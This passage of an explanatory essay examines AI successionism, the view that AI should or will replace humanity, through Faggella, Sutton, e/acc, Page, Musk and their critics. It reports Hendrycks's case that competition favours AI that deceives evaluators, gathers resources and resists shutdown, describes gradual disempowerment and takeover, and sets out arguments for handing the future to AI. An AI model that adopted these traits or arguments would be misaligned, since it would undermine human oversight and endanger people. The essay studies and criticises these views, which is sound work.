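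Faggella's essay *Potentia and Potestas: Achieving the Goldilocks Zone of AGI Governance* takes its title from Spinoza's two Latin words for power. Potentia is a thing's own power to act, while potestas is authority over others. With too little potestas, rival companies and countries race, and the first system to arrive takes over, whether or not it is worthy. With too much, some authority keeps every mind, human or artificial, at its present level permanently. Faggella wants enough international governance to stop the race but not so much that nothing greater than humans can ever appear. He told Sutner that there should be the right amount of regulation, which leaves open who would set the amount and who would loosen the controls when the time came.

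Faggella's criteria rank rule by a worthy AI first, permanent human rule second and rule by an unfeeling AI last. If the only options are that AI takes over or that humans use AI to stay in control permanently, the choice therefore depends on how likely the AI is to be worthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worthy successor would be 1,000 times as valuable as permanent human rule and an unworthy one would have no value. Handing over would then be the better bet whenever the chance of a worthy successor was above 1 in 1,000. On those terms a wild gamble looks reasonable, as it did to de Garis's Cosmists.

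The option of waiting defeats the case for taking the gamble now. If a century of research raised the chance of a worthy successor from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected value would rise from 100 to 500 times that of permanent human rule. The delay would use up only one century of the billions of years ahead. Somebody who cares about the far future as much as Faggella does should therefore be among the last to race, and should object to human control only if it is permanent. But this calculation leaves out consent, the lack of which was the Terrans' main complaint against the Cosmists. It also assumes that after a century people could tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

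### What his guests would ask of a successor

Some of Faggella's guests require less of a successor than he does. *Martin Rees*, his interview with the British cosmologist, is subtitled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The contented AI that never changes would pass a test of consciousness alone, but that test is surely too weak, since cows are conscious and nobody proposes to step aside for them. Rees presumably means conscious machines that are also far more capable than people, so he needs something like the crab argument as well.

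The philosopher Joe Carlsmith barely accepts the question. In *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a civilization that has grown wiser, and AI is a set of tools that might help people think more clearly and recognize what is good. An AI without experiences would do no harm in that role, provided people kept making the decisions. This is hardly succession by the usual definition, but it has one advantage over Faggella's plan: people would get better at judging before they had to make any irreversible decisions.

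Bratton, the philosopher of technology, treats intelligence as a planet-wide process that technology and evolution shape together. On that view there may be no single heir to examine. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, similarly describes AGI in *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life* as a new kind of cell that joins an existing body, which goes on living. Neither of Faggella's traits covers how the newcomer treats everyone else, but Shear's comparison suggests that this matters, because a cell that thrives at the expense of the tissue around it is a cancer, however vigorous it is.

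### Testing for worth

A being could have both of Faggella's traits, sentience and growing potentia, and still be cruel. For example, a conscious AI might keep discovering new sciences and new pleasures while tormenting lesser minds because it finds their reactions interesting. Faggella does ask whether humanity's fading out will be friendly, but he does not include friendliness among the traits.

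Faggella would probably reply with the argument from his San Francisco talk that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered and that people should not cling to the values they have. Some human ideas of kindness might look as narrow to a greater mind as a crab's concerns look to people, but pain is bad for whoever feels it, and discovering higher goods does not excuse causing it. Faggella requires a successor to be sentient because experiences matter, and if they matter, so does the suffering that a successor causes. He could add a third trait, such as concern for other sentient beings, without giving up anything else in his view.

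People can at least recognize sentience in one another, but recognizing it in a machine is much harder. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind who appeared on The Trajectory, points out that a fluent chatbot can seem convincingly conscious without being so, because it has learned from vast amounts of writing in which people describe their feelings. She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test to get around this problem. Researchers would exclude everything people have said about consciousness from an AI's training, then see whether it still arrived at ideas such as a mind leaving its body. Today's language models have already been trained on the material this test would exclude.

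Looking inside the machine does not settle whether it is conscious either, because theories of consciousness differ on what to look for. On some theories, the right organization of information is enough. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, and its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Moravec's story of the robot surgeon has the same problem, since the patient's report of "no difference" does not prove that the simulation is conscious.

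Mistakes about whether a machine has feelings are not all equally bad. If people wrongly decide that it has none, they may mistreat it, which could be a terrible wrong, but they can find out later and stop. Nobody would be left to discover the opposite mistake if humanity had already let the machine replace it. This is a reason to give a machine that might have feelings some protection long before letting it take humanity's place.

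Autopoiesis is easier to observe, since people can watch an AI invent things for decades. But it is harder to trust, because nobody can inspect in advance the later character of a mind that keeps transforming itself. The better a candidate does on this test, the less anyone can infer from its present sentience or kindness about what it will be like in a thousand years. It would be much easier to vouch for the contented AI that Faggella rejects.

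Somebody has to decide whether a successor is worthy, and Faggella's crab argument makes that hard. If the successor's goods are as far beyond people as music is beyond a crab, people can't tell whether it has reached them. Faggella might answer that they don't need to understand those goods in detail. A child can see that an adult knows more mathematics without being able to follow any of it, and people could use his two traits as signs of worth in the same way. That is a fair answer, and probably the best use for the traits, but the cruel AI shows the same signs, so they don't distinguish it from a worthy successor.

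Forethought, a research group that also favours a kind of handoff to AI, opens a related argument with a line from *The Evitable Conflict*, Asimov's short story about machines that run the economy. Forethought worries mainly about handing important moral decisions to the wrong kind of AI, and treats the choice of AI as the main question. People could in principle hand over such decisions one at a time and still be around to compare the results. Faggella's successor takes over the whole future, so there is no trial period to find out whether the judges were wrong.

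In September 2025 Faggella organized an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Most attendees were successionists, but Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and that this was still possible. Keeping AI as a tool would wrong nobody if it felt nothing, but if it were conscious, keeping it that way forever might be slavery. Carson could reply that people are free not to build conscious AI.

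Faggella called him brave for coming and told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". It was a friendly joke, but if it is true, most of the country does not want a successor at all. Yet Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that people would gladly prefer to themselves.

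## The public dispute over succession, 2015 to 2026

Technology executives had been arguing over succession for about ten years by the time Faggella held his symposiums. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, takes the story from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Page also thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win, according to a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes.

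Musk gave his own account under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the jury OpenAI existed because of that insult. The remark about extinction rests on Musk's word, and he had a stake in the lawsuit. He also testified that Page had predicted utopia, so Page may not have expected the extinction that Musk asked him about.

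Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Philosophers had long used the word to criticise how people treat animals, and Page extended it to minds that did not yet exist. Anyone who accepts the charge should give equal weight to the interests of humans and digital minds. That is hard to reconcile with letting the best minds win, because the losers' interests carry no weight in a contest.

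### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. In his view, people can best serve that drive by building advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon wrote that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether intelligence runs on cells or chips.

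In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes the physical argument behind this. According to this argument, matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy itself, so futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy are more likely. One goal of e/acc is to speed up this process.

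Even if the physics is right, no duty follows from it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that we cannot infer how things ought to be solely from how they are. Algae that choke a lake capture more energy than the clear water did, but no one feels obliged to help them. And if physics favours the outcome as strongly as Verdon believes, a movement to bring it about is hardly necessary.

A supporter could drop the physics and say that intelligence is good, that it has given people medicine and knowledge, and that more of it would be better still. That argument is respectable, but it depends entirely on the claim that intelligence is good and gets no support from the trend. It also faces Faggella's problem of showing that greater powers bring higher goods to someone.

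Many people who like e/acc probably want faster technology and give little thought to whether AI should succeed humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote in his manifesto that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is incompatible with succession.

### Sutton's argument

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He set out his case for succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

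1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. The second possibility makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it also means the argument does not show that AI will replace humanity.

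The first step is weaker than it looks, because people can restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Countries that disagreed about much else phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though those chemicals had cheap substitutes and superintelligence has none. The fourth step fits the history of humans and other apes but not politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. When Sutton presented similar ideas in Toronto, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton could answer that a modest advantage is enough if it lasts for centuries.

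Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building an intelligent machine would be a triumph of that effort. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. In his view, living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, while designers understand what they make and so can improve it faster and in more ways. He thinks people should be proud to begin this stage.

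The four stages are also open to Hume's objection, since coming later does not make a stage better. The contrast between copying and design also does not describe current AI very well, because developers train their largest models and only partly understand the results, as with de Garis's evolved circuits. Patel said that people were worried about giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand", and Sutton did not claim that anyone fully understood them.

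Sutton answers the charge that he derives a duty from a trend by saying that he is only being realistic. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, people can still decide how to feel about it, and he encourages them to "think positively". That advice is sensible if the outcome is fixed, but he also says the outcome could be good or bad, and people who can influence it need to know what would make it good.

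Sutton names no quality that the successor must have, not even consciousness. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. He came close to setting a condition on the handover when he said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. But when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that "it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. No one would volunteer to be wiped out, so either voluntariness is not a firm condition or his answer to Price was a slip.

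### Valuable to whom?

In his answer, Sutton assumes that a universe can be better or worse in itself, whatever happens to the people in it. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that idea in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to one another, and they can take their own side without first showing that they matter to the universe. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without humans. In his view, a person persuaded to help them would be mistaken about whose side to be on.

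Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, also holds that value is always value to someone. Samuel, who interviewed her, puts this as "we're valuable to us". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor argues that calling AI "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human.

Successionists have a good reply. If a digital mind can suffer, and its pain is as bad for it as a burn is for a person, then relieving that pain is valuable to someone too. Williams's principle does not require that this someone be made of cells, and anyone who discounts the pain because of what the sufferer is made of needs to give a reason. People have often discounted the pain of slaves, foreigners and animals, and the reasons they gave now look like excuses. David Shapiro, who rejects replacement, grants that nothing physical makes humans special,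 unless they have souls or something similar.

Williams thought that "he's one of us" differs from a racist's preference, because racists defending their preference resort to false claims about inferiority, whereas nearly everyone accepts "he's a human being" as a reason in itself. This isn't fully convincing, since a reason can seem obvious to everyone who benefits from it, and no digital mind has yet had a say.

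But partiality does not have to rest on biology. People love their children, their languages and the work they have begun, and would still love them if their own neurons turned out to be silicon. These attachments justify spending more on one's own family than on strangers, but not torturing strangers or keeping conscious machines in misery because it is convenient. Equal concern for machines also gives no one a reason to remove the people already here.

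The reply therefore works against people who would ignore digital minds, but it does not show that humanity should give way to them. To show that, a successionist must also claim that only the total amount of value matters and that individuals may be sacrificed to increase it. Many opponents of speciesism would reject that view too.

### What competition selects for

Even if a better mind should inherit the future, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to doubt that the actual heir will be better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and survives or spreads at different rates because of them, and that AI systems meet these conditions. Firms build many versions, copy what worked in earlier ones and drop those that do badly in the market. Over many rounds, the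 systems that remain will be good at spreading, which may include deceiving their evaluators, gathering resources and making themselves hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the biologist's sense, which requires no bad intentions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI sought power. States and firms have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens much less. Any firm or government that keeps humans in charge out of principle risks losing to one that doesn't, and the winners can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour.

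In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an extreme example of a bad successor, a machine built to make paperclips that turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, has no interest in philosophy and destroys every record of human history for the atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, raise the same worry in answering the charge of speciesism. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, they write that they care about other minds and oppose the machines because they think the machines would also fail to fulfill those wider values.

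But evolution also produced friendship and parental love, and a successionist can fairly ask why it would not do the same in AIs. Hendrycks thinks that the mechanisms behind human kindness, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would give AIs little reason to be kind to people who are not their kin and have little to offer. (The same difficulty arises with Moravec's free machines in space.) Sutton's distinction between copying and design suggests a stronger answer, since designers can choose traits, as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. That worked because the breeders decided which animals would have pups. If competing firms choose the traits of AIs, they will choose whatever sells, so somebody has to set rules for all of them. Yet in *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to seek decentralised cooperation rather than centralised control based on fear. He is right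 that a central authority could abuse its power, but it is hard to see who else could set those rules.

### The right of the stronger

Price first came across Sutton's views in a post asking why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it became smarter than they are. Price thinks this amounts to "might makes right". The same rule would let a clever nation conquer a less clever one, and colonial powers defended their conquests in roughly those terms. Someone who thinks the colonial powers were wrong but accepts the rule for machines needs to explain why.

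Patel pressed Sutton with a similar case, saying that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were kin. Sutton answered that most people already have no influence over who controls atom bombs or governments, and that humanity's record is far from perfect. Patel replied that he would want to know what kind of change he was agreeing to. Sutton's complaint about the present is fair, but it doesn't support giving power to a successor whom even fewer people could influence.

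Sutton was more persuasive when he turned the accusation around. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way and warned against feeling entitled to control it because humans were here first. Keeping conscious machines as permanent servants would be wrong on the same principle as conquest by AI.

Samuel agrees with the successionists that moral concern should extend beyond humans. She criticises a humanism that values only humans as they are now, points out that the species has always changed itself, and takes seriously the possibility that conscious AIs might hate their lives. She disagrees with the successionists only over whether one kind of mind must make way for another. Under her "new humanism", many kinds of minds would live alongside one another.

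The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks such coexistence is implausible. Torres argues that once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless and would take up resources that posthumans could use for other things, so the humans would soon die out. This is a real danger if the new minds value others only for their usefulness. But pensioners and infants survive among people who don't need their labour, because those people care about them. Whether humans could live beside greater minds would depend on what those minds cared about, and on whether anyone had made sure beforehand that they cared about humans.

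### The argument on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the dispute was partly about why people believe in succession. Kulveit's explanation is that the belief relieves two discomforts for people who build AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but they have usually heard the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe. They may also grieve at the thought that machines will outdo everything humans are proud of. If they believe AI is humanity's rightful heir, they can see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress.

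Some readers objected that the same approach could explain away almost any belief. Fear of AI catastrophe, for instance, might appeal to people who enjoy possessing a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that ethics and the far future are so difficult that a clever person can find impressive reasons for nearly anything, and that hardly any philosophers defend the views in question. The readers were right that a comforting belief can still be true. A suspicious motive is a reason to recheck the argument, but Kulveit's main text deliberately does not do so.

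His appendix does contain a good argument. He says successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if the forms likely to happen without any precautions were good. Sutton's statements fit this description. He told Patel that succession could turn out badly, but NUS News reports that he told an audience in Singapore the result would be an "unalloyed good".

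In another exchange on the forum, a critic imagined someone offering to replace a real forest with plastic plants that were greener and had more of every quality visitors said they liked. The critic argued that people cannot list everything they value, so a successor built from such a list would leave things out. Readers answered that plastic plants would obviously make a worse forest, and described a better one with giant trees, more animals and no mosquitoes. Improvement is possible, but the readers could recognise the better forest only because they already knew what they loved about forests. People would have much less basis for judging whether minds far beyond their own were an improvement.

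### Influence inside AI companies

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On October 5, 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that humanity is building a successor species.

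The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still expresses concern about AI safety. But Musk runs an AI company, so even an ambiguous statement from him matters more than a plain one from Sutton. Landymore points out that Sutton neither runs a large AI firm nor designs its models.

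Most of the other evidence is weaker. Samuel met employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's New York symposium, and one researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told her that it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold such views but that they occupy "stations of great influence". He gave no names or numbers. Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company, though someone could invest in efficient computers without holding any theory about the cosmos.

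None of these reports identifies a company that has made succession its goal, or a model that a company trained or released to bring it about. Samuel herself writes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values. Profit and rivalry are enough to explain the race to build AI, so its speed is not evidence that the people running it are successionists. Torres argues that the label makes support look smaller than it is, because many technologists who reject succession by AI want humans to become digital beings themselves. Including these technologists makes the group much larger, but it counts them as favouring extinction only because Torres predicts that ordinary humans would not survive the change.

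Resignation may be more common than enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation in San Francisco with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. The man expected AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome", he said, but he saw no way to stop it and thought it much better than everyone dying. After three weeks in the city, Teslo had already found that this attitude was not unusual.
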